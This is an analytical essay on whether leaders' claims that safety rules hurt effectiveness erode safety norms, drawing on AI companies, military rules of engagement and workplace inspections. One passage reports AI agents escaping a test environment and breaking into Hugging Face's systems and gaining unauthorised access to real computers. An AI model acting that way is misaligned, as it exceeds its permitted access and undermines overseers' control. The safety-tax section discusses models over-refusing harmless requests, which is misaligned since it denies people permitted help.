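Survey respondents ticked the precautions they took with generative AI. The researchers analysed eight of these, from protecting private data (47% did this) to adversarial testing (14%), in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Respondents also ticked which of four things their organisation had: leaders who had "expressed commitment to responsible AI", written principles, a policy on generative AI, and clear incentives to use it responsibly.

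Smith and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.5 raises those odds to 0.625, a chance of about 38%, so the chance nearly doubles rather than growing 2.5 times. The table applies the lowest and highest ratios for three of the conditions to a person who starts with a 20% chance of taking a precaution.

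| Condition | Lowest odds ratio | Highest odds ratio | What a 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders have expressed commitment | 1.94 | 4.42 | 33% to 52% |
| Written principles | 1.83 (protecting data) | 7.06 (training in responsible AI) | 31% to 64% |
| Policy on generative AI | 2.20 (auditing AI tools) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) | 35% to 78% |

The paper's highest odds ratio, for adversarial testing, would make someone with a 20% chance of doing such testing about four times as likely to do it. The abstract's phrase "up to fourteen times more likely" overstates this, since fourteen times 20% is more than 100%. The ratio is also imprecise, because only about 43 respondents did adversarial testing.

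Clear incentives had a statistically significant link to six of the eight precautions. The exceptions were protecting data and documenting how a system works, which one person can do cheaply without asking anyone. Audits and adversarial tests need money and other people's time, so it makes sense that they depend more on what the company rewards.

The ranges in the table overlap and the conditions probably occur together, so the table is only weak evidence that a written policy matters more than a leader's words. A company whose leaders talk about responsible AI is likely to have principles as well, and Smith and colleagues suspect that some companies introduce a policy and a testing programme together.

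The survey also cannot show that any of the conditions caused the precautions. The same person reported both, and someone who ticks many boxes in one list may tick many in the next. That habit would produce ratios above 1 even if leaders had no influence. A person who already tests AI systems also has more reason to notice what leaders say about testing.

The bigger limitation for trade-off claims is that Smith and colleagues measured leaders' commitment to safety but not their hostility to it. A respondent who left the leadership box empty might work for someone who mocks safety tests or someone who has never mentioned them. If most of these leaders were silent, the ratios mainly compare support with silence, and contempt could reduce precautions by much more or much less. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in information technology, so the survey is also a better guide to companies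 that use AI than to those that build the leading models.

The interviews suggest that leaders' words might affect whether people raise concerns. One product manager said that when leaders make clear "we're not gonna be cowboys about this", other people feel free to say what worries them. At OceanGate, a director used the same word with pride ("we're cowboys") to dismiss a contractor who had raised a concern. Another interviewee described wanting a promotion but being unable to get one without shipping a product. A third saw "a void" between companies' stated missions and their conduct. This gap is an example of decoupling, and Uber's rarely enforced ban on operators using phones is a more dangerous one.

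Earlier researchers had found that engineers and AI ethicists think product managers decide ethical questions. But the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior managers had set, and some assumed another team had already checked the product. If everyone looks to the level above for standards, a chief executive's contempt for testing might spread further than it would in a factory with strict supervisors. However, a product manager who thinks safety is another team's job may already do so little about it that the chief executive's words could hardly make them do less.

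### Sergey Brin's memo to Google's AI researchers

In February 2025 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sent a memo to hundreds of employees at Google DeepMind, the company's AI division. The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'* reproduces it. Brin wrote that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" and that the company needed to "trust our users". A punt here is presumably a chatbot answer that avoids the question.

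Brin's word "nanny" is dismissive, and his memo gave no figures for how many useful answers the filters blocked. His complaint was still reasonable, because a filter that blocks a harmless question makes the product worse and protects nobody. But he did not distinguish those filters from the ones that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, so a researcher who wanted to loosen either kind could cite the memo.

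Brin also recommended working 60 hours a week and coming into the office every weekday, and complained about slow internal tools. If Google's filters later became weaker, haste could be the reason. A few months earlier, chief executive Sundar Pichai had already told employees they needed to "move faster as a company", according to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*. His remark was ordinary pressure to work faster and did not criticize safety.

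It is uncertain how much authority Brin's words carried. He was a board member with no formal management role, and Demis Hassabis ran the division. If Zohar and Luria's findings apply, researchers would have paid more attention to how their own team leaders reacted than to what Brin said. But few employees would treat a founder as just another board member, and he was reportedly involved in some hiring decisions (Fortune, 2025).

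There is no public record of whether staff then removed or weakened any filters. Some employees told The Verge it was ironic that Brin, who had retired in 2019, was recommending 12-hour days, so his advice about hours, at least, seems not to have inspired everyone. The Verge printed no reply from Google. In a later report on responsible AI, Google (2026) wrote that it still uses safety filters and evaluates a wide range of risks before each launch. This does not show whether Google weakened its filters, since a company can keep them and set them to block less.

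Outsiders could investigate this more easily at Google than at the Pentagon, because the public can use Google's models. A researcher could put the same set of harmless and dangerous questions to versions built before and after the memo. If the newer versions answered more of the harmless questions and still refused the dangerous ones, staff would have fixed the nuisance Brin complained about without weakening the protection. If they answered more of both, the memo might have done harm. The researcher would need to test rival companies' models too, in case the whole industry was moving the same way.

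Brin has also described a trade-off more candidly, saying that Google had been "too scared" to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", and that OpenAI "ran with it" (Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*). Other people can check and dispute his claim that caution lost Google its lead over a competitor. In the same answer he said that Google had invested too little in computing power, so even by his account caution was only part of the problem.

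### Meta, xAI and Mistral

The best-documented remarks by a Meta leader to staff in this period were about leaks. In early 2025 the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told a company meeting that Meta had fired more than 20 people for leaking and that their motives made no difference. "We just fire those people," he said, according to The Verge. He did not mention safety or claim that safety rules reduce effectiveness. But an engineer thinking of warning the public about an unsafe product would have heard that good intentions would not protect them from being fired.

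Meta's communications team had also shared The Verge's report of the firings widely among employees, so each employee could assume the others knew about them. Somebody promptly leaked Bosworth's remarks despite the threat.

A later assessment suggests that the problem at Meta extends to criticism in general. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies using the judgements of seven outside experts. It rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but finds that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, though Meta did answer its questionnaire.

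xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has written about safety in favourable terms while promising less. Like other leading developers, it publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it will manage catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the versions that xAI published in February and August 2025. In the first, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the second it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately likewise became a statement that it "may notify" them. The company gave no clear justification for the changes.

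Leaders' attitudes have more influence when a company says only that it "may" arrange an outside test. If the company has promised the test, an engineer can point to the promise when a manager wants to skip it. Without a promise, the engineer has to guess what the leaders want, and will take a dismissive remark to mean they don't want the test. The published frameworks don't show what xAI's leaders tell their engineers. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which did not answer the institute's questionnaire.

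The French company Mistral came last of the nine. The Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. The ranking is only limited evidence that dismissive leaders produce unsafe companies, because the reviewers also graded companies on their public messaging. A company whose leaders dismissed the risks would lose marks even if its engineers tested everything. Mistral also lost marks in another category because it had published no safety framework.

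### Researchers who resigned

Several safety researchers have left AI companies and publicly complained that the companies put products ahead of safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, did so in May 2024. These researchers saw how their companies made decisions, so their accounts have a value that outside assessments lack.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. According to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately replied to the news agency, but Anthropic had recently announced steps to put safety ahead of speed where the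 two conflict.

In its statement, Anthropic accepts that safety can slow it down and says it puts safety first anyway. If Coxon is right, competition pushed the company away from that priority despite what its leaders said. His resignation is therefore better evidence about production pressure than about leaders who scorn safety rules.

David Robinson made a similar complaint about OpenAI. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches and resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) summarises his essay in The Atlantic, where he argued that the problem was the company's culture and not a missing rule. He thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He repeated on American public radio that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI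 safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

Robinson also criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A leader can defend this method without contempt for safety, because real use reveals faults that tests miss. Robinson's proposed alternative is nuclear-level safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

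OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Even if that is true, Robinson may still be right, because a company's safeguards can improve every month and still fall further behind if the danger from its systems grows faster. The answer also does not address whether staff have enough time between launches to use the practices properly.

People who resign in public are a biased sample of employees. Suppose two companies each have 2,000 staff. At the first, 5% think the safety culture is broken, and 4% of those people quit and say so publicly. At the second, half the staff think it is broken, but only 0.4% of them quit and say so publicly. Each company has four public resignations, although ten times as many employees at the second think the safety culture is broken. Unvested shares, legal agreements and worries about finding another job could explain why so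 few critics at the second company speak out.

Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). This makes it easier to believe he meant what he said. It also makes him unusual, since most people with doubts would probably have waited. Employees who were content when they left had no reason to publish an essay, and few journalists would have interviewed them.

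These departures may change norms. In the worked example with bunched costs, replacing the most committed fifth of the engineers ended testing. Nobody has published figures that would show whether an AI company is close to the point where this would happen. But Robinson wrote that after three and a half years at OpenAI he was "among the longest-tenured employees". Rapid hiring could explain this as easily as resignations. Either way, most of his colleagues must have learned what was normal from people who had not been there long themselves, and if practice had once been stricter, few could have remembered it.

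A public resignation can also encourage people who stay. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Employees who had kept similar doubts to themselves then knew that a senior colleague shared them. Hubinger's reply also suggests that senior researchers at Anthropic can contradict the company's public image and keep their jobs, though it is weaker evidence that a new recruit could do the same.

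Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, and no reports connect them to Robinson's resignation. But colleagues who didn't know the details could have become more careful about what they said.

OpenAI publishes its launch safety reports, so a researcher could study one effect of Robinson's departure by comparing the reports he led with later ones and counting the tests described and failures disclosed in each. Shorter reports with fewer disclosed failures would be a warning sign, though the later models might also have fewer faults.

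### What companies have promised in writing

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest in that category, with 75%, for promising to make attention to risk part of engineers' daily work, to interview engineering teams about early signs of danger, and to hold regular safety drills.

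A separate criterion, "tone from the top", was whether leaders commit to managing risk. Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 10%.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded documents. A company with careful engineers but a short framework would score badly. xAI scored 50% on risk culture, well above most of the other companies, partly because it wrote that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. The Future of Life Institute, however, gave xAI a failing grade overall. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how engineers behave, but they show how rarely companies have made public promises about culture that anyone could hold them to.

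Companies can also withdraw their public promises. In February 2026 Anthropic issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, unlike xAI, published extensive reasons. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some made pausing depend on what competitors did.

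Anthropic's leaders regularly praise safety, so a company can loosen a safety rule even when its leaders don't hold such rules in contempt. Leaders can sincerely argue that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the careful one loses influence and the world may be no safer. But every company can make this argument about competition, and if all of them accept it, none will pause.

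How Anthropic's staff understood the change is unknown. If Zohar and Polachek are right about how employees infer priorities, staff who saw the company withdraw a pledge because keeping it might mean falling behind would conclude that it could withdraw other safety rules too. A more favourable interpretation is that the company admitted it would not keep the pledge. A promise that everyone expects a company to break is already decoupled from practice, so removing it brings the policy into line with what the company will do. The better way to close such a gap is to bring practice up to the policy, which Smith and colleagues call "recoupling".

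A leader can loosen a rule and still act cautiously. Anthropic withdrew its pledge, but Amodei chose to delay training by six weeks in 2026. Without the pledge, however, outsiders and the company's own engineers have less to appeal to if the next chief executive doesn't want to delay.

Companies have also loosened their limits on military work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. When interviewers asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. By this reasoning, a company can follow its own rule without knowing whether its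 product contributed to a disaster.

The Institute concludes that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not reliably indicate what the companies do. Dismissive statements might be somewhat more informative, because they do little to improve a company's reputation. Brin wrote his memo for a small internal audience and probably did not expect the public to read it, so it is better evidence of what he wanted than a press release would be, though it is not evidence of what his researchers did.

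### Normalisation without a hostile leader

Barkett and colleagues offer an explanation of how safety could decline at companies whose leaders praise it. They describe four mechanisms behind the normalisation of deviance:

- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof. People who want to delay a launch have to show that it is dangerous, when others should have to show that it is safe.
- A model that passes its tests and causes no visible disaster makes both the model and the tests look adequate.
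- Safety teams, product teams and executives receive different information, so a warning may never reach anyone who can act on it.
- Independent oversight weakens because the companies write, run and enforce most of the tests themselves.

A different mechanism stood out in each of the disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied. They argue that AI companies have all four mechanisms at once, and that none of these companies is much more than a decade old. Boeing, by contrast, had five decades of experience with the 737 when it designed the 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019.

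None of the four mechanisms requires a leader to attack safety rules, but a trade-off claim could strengthen the first. After Brin's memo, a researcher who wanted to keep a filter might have felt they had to justify it, whereas previously the person who wanted to remove it would have had to make the case. The memo could have had this effect even on researchers who thought Brin was wrong.

The argument rests on analogy, and some of the evidence does not fit it well. Barkett and colleagues cite the departures of safety researchers as a sign that warnings do not reach the people who decide. But Coxon and Robinson complained mainly about priorities and pace. If executives hear the warnings and launch anyway because they fear losing a race, they are closer to the "amoral calculators" whom Barkett and colleagues contrast with people who have stopped noticing the danger. Better reporting channels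 would help people who have stopped noticing, but would do little to change the decisions of executives who already hear the warnings.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Barkett and colleagues treat the Hugging Face incident as a sign that their concern is no longer hypothetical. But the two companies do not seem to have fully normalised such escapes, since both paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

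One pause does not show that a company's safety norms are holding, since NASA's engineers also analysed the first O-ring damage carefully before they accepted it. A sign of weakening norms would be a series of similar incidents, each receiving a weaker response than the last. Outsiders could track this if companies disclosed every escape, how long they paused, and what they changed before resuming.

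### Missing staff surveys

Evidence from staff would help separate leaders' influence from that of competition, but there is very little of it. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire has 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. Companies fill it in themselves, and five of the nine did so for the 2026 edition. A company can truthfully report a policy against retaliation that its employees would not dare to rely on, so researchers would need to ask the employees directly.

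Smith and colleagues asked employees whether a supervisor encourages people to use AI responsibly and whether concern about being labelled a "troublemaker" is an obstacle. They did not ask about leaders who disparage safety rules, and most respondents worked outside the technology industry.

No one appears to have published a survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI about how their leaders talk about safety, or a comparison of safety climate there before and after a statement such as Brin's. The companies may well ask staff about these things internally. If Google surveyed its AI researchers in both 2024 and 2025, it could already have the best available evidence on whether a founder's contempt for filters changed what those researchers thought their colleagues and managers wanted.

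## Whether safety constraints do reduce effectiveness

Sergey Brin may have been right that Google's filters blocked useful answers, and Hegseth may be right that some rules of engagement lead to soldiers' deaths. If such a claim is true, keeping quiet about it would leave staff with a bad rule, but staff who act on a false claim give up the rule's protection without becoming more effective.

Leaders who claim that safety rules reduce effectiveness have good arguments. A two-week test delays a system by two weeks unless it can run alongside other work, and operators do without the system in the meantime. Vague rules also cause delay. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) points out that soldiers who are unsure how a rule applies at a checkpoint may hesitate or overreact. The problem in such cases is ambiguity, so clarifying the rule could make soldiers'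 responses both faster and safer than loosening it would.

Safety testing may also let rivals catch up. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (2026) summarises a student debate at Harvard in which one team argued that falling behind in technology is the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. The other team replied that a technological lead doesn't make a country safer by itself. The effect of a delay also depends on the size of the lead. If the rival doesn't test too, a two-week test uses up most of a three-week lead but little of a two-year one. If both countries drop their tests to gain two weeks, neither gets further ahead of the other and both end up with less reliable systems.

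Finally, useless rules can accumulate because an official who removes a rule may be blamed for the next accident, but won't be blamed for keeping a rule that does nothing.

### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

International forces reportedly killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008, or 39% of all civilian deaths that year. On 2 July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan (ISAF), issued a tactical directive to reduce such deaths. The ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reprints the public parts. McChrystal told leaders at all levels to "scrutinize and limit" air support against houses and other places likely to contain civilians. He allowed bombs and artillery against residential compounds only under narrow conditions, which remain secret, with an exception for self-defence when troops had no other option.

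McChrystal openly acknowledged a trade-off when he tightened a rule on the use of force. He wrote that disciplined use of force "entails risks to our troops", but judged that alienating the population would create far greater ones.

Many soldiers thought the drawbacks were too great. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) quotes a US Army Ranger commander on one raid. A platoon came under fire from a two-storey compound, and one Ranger was seriously wounded. The platoon's weapons could not get through the thick walls, so it asked for a missile from a supporting helicopter. Superiors refused and told the platoon to withdraw.

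The complaint that the directive led to deaths became prominent after an ambush at Ganjgal in September 2009 killed five Americans and eight Afghan soldiers. An opinion article in the New York Times blamed the restrictions for the lack of fire support. *Ganjgal report leaked* (2010) quotes a journalist who had been with the Marines and obtained the official report. Investigators found that the directive was not the cause, although officers in the battle had believed it was. Headquarters staff had failed to follow the fighting, and one officer refused to send a nearby helicopter gunship partly because the requests hadn't come through his brigade. DVIDS's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* adds that the right people had not taken part in planning fire and air support. The directive may still have had some influence, since one major gave the nearby village as one of his reasons for refusing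 artillery. But soldiers who resent a rule can easily blame it for a failure that had other causes.

The directive's benefit to civilians is easier to measure. In the following year, civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28%, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. ISAF caused about 0.04 civilian casualties per combat incident before the directive and about 0.02 afterwards, while the insurgents' rate stayed at roughly 0.15.

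Leaders' words may have changed conduct before the written directive did. According to Felter and Shapiro, the fall in risk to civilians from ISAF began in late May 2009, when its commander started to stress civilian casualties, about five weeks before the directive. However, ISAF was changing commanders at the time, and Felter and Shapiro's figures are four-week averages from a single year, which blur the date of any change.

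Restraint harmed civilians too, because limits on firepower also protected the Taliban. Felter and Shapiro think this probably contributed to a sharp rise in total civilian deaths that year, most of which the Taliban caused.

They do not estimate how many soldiers died because of the directive. In a 2016 article that the ICRC reprints, General David Petraeus and Christopher Kolenda report that civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41% between 2010 and 2012, while US losses in ground engagements fell by 22%. So restraint did not stop soldiers from becoming safer. But the United Nations linked the drop in civilian deaths in 2012 partly to reduced ground fighting, which would have reduced soldiers' losses under any rules.

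When Petraeus took over in July 2010, he found McChrystal's directive generally sound, but some subordinate commanders had added their own restrictions. He barred them from doing so. The soldiers had been right that rules were accumulating, and Petraeus could remove the extra ones while keeping the original directive.

### Civilian deaths and later attacks

McChrystal argued on military grounds that killing civilians would bring more attacks on his troops. Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, tested this in Iraq. They followed 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009, using the non-profit Iraq Body Count's records of civilian deaths and military reports of 168,730 insurgent attacks.

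Heavy fighting produces both civilian deaths and further attacks, so simply comparing the two would mislead. Condra and Shapiro instead compared weeks in districts with similar recent levels and trends of violence, because in such weeks whether a stray bullet hits somebody depends largely on who happens to be standing where.

In this comparison, each civilian killed by the US-led Coalition predicted 0.16 more insurgent attacks per 100,000 people in the following week. A typical Coalition incident killed two civilians, and the average district had about 277,000 people, so one incident predicted about 0.9 extra attacks (0.16 × 2 × 2.77).

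The size of the effect is much less certain than this figure suggests. Condra and Shapiro's main regression, which relates weekly changes in attacks to earlier changes in killings, gives an estimate of 0.0027, compared with 0.16 from the matched comparison. At the lower rate, about 67 typical incidents would produce one extra attack. The matched comparison leaves out many quiet weeks, which may explain part of the gap. Attacks rose after Coalition killings in both analyses, but a commander deciding how much risk to accept would want to know whether a typical incident leads to one extra attack or a small fraction of one.

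Condra and Shapiro think civilians give or withhold information to punish whichever side harms them. Consistent with this, shootings and roadside bombings, which informers can help to foil, rose after Coalition killings of civilians, but rocket and mortar attacks from a distance did not. Attacks also tended to fall after insurgents killed civilians. Felter and Shapiro cite an estimate that a typical Coalition incident that harmed civilians led to 1.6 fewer tips in the province the following week.

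The Iraqi result may not transfer well to other wars. The rise in attacks lasted two to five weeks, and Condra and Shapiro found it only in the more urban districts. In Afghanistan, an ISAF advisory team found a rise that lasted 14 weeks, but that team, which Felter had led, also promoted courageous restraint. Condra and Shapiro also cite research on Chechnya in which random shelling of villages reduced later insurgent activity in those villages. Brutality sometimes achieves its military aim, so the case for protecting civilians can't rest entirely on military advantage.

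Felter and Shapiro limit their argument to conflicts where the population's help decides the outcome. They write that when two armies fight over territory, civilian deaths do little to stop either side from massing firepower and seizing ground. An article in War on the Rocks describes critics who say that limits stricter than the law's minimum would cause hesitation and get soldiers killed in a large war. The article itself warns that large battles in crowded cities put more civilians at risk. A targeting system that mistakes houses for barracks could thus seriously harm its own side's war effort in one kind of war and barely affect it in another, though it would kill families in both.

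Some commanders argue that speed protects civilians. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) quotes General Townsend, who said in 2017 that the best way to end the suffering in Mosul and Raqqa was to win there "and do it fast". The argument holds if a short, violent battle kills fewer people than a long, careful one. But without an estimate of both death tolls, a commander could use it to justify almost any bombardment.

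### Safety and the survival of firms

Evidence from industry is less dramatic but covers far more cases. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used a Californian programme that chose workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. It compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that inspectors could have visited but didn't.

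In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that workplace inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The reduction lasted at least five years. The researchers used insurance claims instead of the firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms record injuries more thoroughly, and better records can look like a rise in injuries.

The researchers detected no harm to inspected firms' employment, sales or survival. Estimated employment was 2.7% higher at inspected firms, with a margin of error from −0.5% to +5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from −8.4% to +8.8%, so a substantial loss of sales is possible. About 18 inspected firms and 23 uninspected ones did not survive until 2006. With so few closures, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect on survival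 in either direction.

A larger federal trial found a smaller benefit. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers 13,251 workplaces and reports that being on the list for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It found no significant effect on the workplaces' sales, employment or survival.

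In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell and colleagues (2020) studied 25 years of records on more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon. Organisations whose workers had made claims for disabling injuries survived up to 56% longer than those with none, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the research team had expected the opposite. The advantage was greatest among large, old organisations, and there was little or none among those with fewer than 30 employees.

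The study was observational, so another factor could explain both the injuries and the longer survival. For example, a busy factory may have both more accidents and better prospects than an idle one. Pagell and colleagues adjusted for growth, output per worker and industry, sometimes using rough substitutes for these measures, but they could not tell from their data why organisations with injuries lasted longer. A small shop can also go years without a serious injury by luck, so an organisation without injury claims isn't necessarily careful.

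The Californian and Oregon results can both be true. An inspector who visits a dangerous plant probably finds some hazards that are cheap to fix, and fixing them may pay for itself. Removing the last hazards costs much more. Rosbach (2020), in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, reports the researchers' view that firms are correct to calculate that preventing all harm to workers would cost them more than not doing so. A manager who says "this guard slows the line and we'd earn more without it" may therefore be right about the firm's profits, but those profits don't fully reflect the harm to a worker who loses a hand.

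### What safety training costs AI models

AI developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers call any resulting loss of ability a "safety tax". In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in an open model trained to reason step by step before answering. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, in two versions. One version included long reasoning before each response, while the other had a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. They then tested the model on mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen.

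| Stage of training | Correct answers (average of three tests) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding safety examples with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on longer examples halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by seven points. Part of that accuracy was lost in repairing damage from the reasoning training, which had more than tripled the share of harmful answers.

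On a second model, the longer examples reduced accuracy on a science test by only one point. On a third, they reduced it by eight points and harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%, so a leader would have been right to call training the third model on them a waste.

The definition of harm also affects the calculation. For example, Huang and colleagues treat a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word as harmful. Many people would call a refusal to answer overcautious, and Brin complained about this sort of refusal. Counting answers to such requests as dangerous exaggerates both the original danger and the benefit of removing it.

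The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight powerful chips, so it caused hardly any delay. It was also simpler than the procedure that inspired it, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Huang and colleagues trained only on safety examples, whereas DeepSeek also aimed to keep refining the model's reasoning during its safety stage.

Researchers have since found safety methods that reduce models' abilities less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier remedies still left a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several newer ones, including freezing the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead added synthetic examples to a model's early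 training and found only a marginal effect on its general abilities. It argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that do little to reduce a model's abilities.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) went further and eliminated the loss in reasoning. Training adjusts a model in many small steps. The method works out one step that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes only the part of the safety step that would harm reasoning.

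For example, suppose a model has just two adjustable numbers. The best step for reasoning is (1, 0) and the best step for safety is (−0.6, 0.8). The −0.6 would undo some of the reasoning step, so the method sets it to zero and takes the safety step (0, 0.8). This preserves the reasoning step but shortens the safety step from 1 to 0.8. To limit this loss, Sun and colleagues also choose reasoning exercises that conflict with safety as little as possible.

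On models of very different sizes, the method improved safety, preserved general reasoning and made the models much less likely to refuse harmless requests. The mathematical guarantee covers only small steps and the kinds of reasoning in the training exercises, so a developer would still need to check other abilities. Even so, the evidence has changed since March 2025, when a leader could point to a measured loss and say that safety training makes models worse at reasoning. A leader who says so now should also explain why the company isn't using a better method.

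### Testing delays and trust

Nobody seems to have published a systematic measurement of how long pre-deployment testing delays AI systems. Even with that figure, a leader would have to compare the delay with the time lost when an untested system fails. Suppose the Pentagon engineer's test takes two weeks, and a serious fault discovered after deployment would take the system out of use for 20 weeks. If the test always catches such faults, it saves time on average when more than one system in ten has one. If it catches only half of them, the threshold is one in five. Below the threshold, the test takes more time than it saves on average, but it may still be worth running because a fault in a targeting system can kill people.

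In its 2022 guidance, by contrast, the Pentagon expected Responsible AI to speed adoption by winning users' trust. GAO reports that the Responsible AI division's job was to build this trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and to simplify policies that got in the way. However, the guidance set out 64 lines of effort, and a programme manager could reasonably doubt that it would speed adoption.

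The argument is plausible for an analyst who has to risk lives on a system's output, but weaker for office software. Use of commercial AI tools at the Pentagon rose sharply in 2026 even though most of the department's Responsible AI posts were empty in February. Users may also trust a system too much, as Uber's operator seems to have done. A good test sometimes shows that people should not trust a system, and it should then slow adoption. Officials who promise that safety work will always speed up adoption are likely to look dishonest when it doesn't.

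### Who bears the cost, and when

The claim that a safety rule reduces effectiveness is most often true in the short run, for the people who have to follow the rule. The Ranger platoon that didn't get its missile bore the risk that day. If restraint kept informers talking, the benefit went to other soldiers over the following weeks, most of whom would never know they had benefited. A sergeant and a general can therefore both be right when they disagree about whether the same rule reduces effectiveness.

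When a safety test delays a launch, the AI developer pays for the delay, but much of the harm from a faulty model falls on people outside the company. The test won't become profitable for the developer over time unless customers, courts or regulators make the developer pay for that harm. Some constraints do reduce effectiveness permanently, and their defenders should admit it. For example, the ban on attacking civilians applies even to an army that could win faster by breaking it.

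Leaders who openly discuss how safety rules reduce effectiveness can often lessen the loss. Soldiers' complaints to their commanders and to Congress about restraint were specific enough for Petraeus to trace part of the problem to restrictions that subordinates had added. Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax, which gave later researchers a baseline to improve on. If a leader only calls the rules stupid, staff can't tell which ones to fix, and those most eager to please may start with whichever rule is easiest to drop.

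## What keeps safety norms in force when leaders turn against them

Leaders can easily drop some rules because nobody outside their office has to agree. At the Pentagon, how easily a rule can be dropped depends largely on whether Congress wrote it into law. The Department of War strategy's Barrier Removal Board can waive the Responsible AI tenets, but not the statute that gives the department an independent director of weapons testing. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that the board turns governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception".

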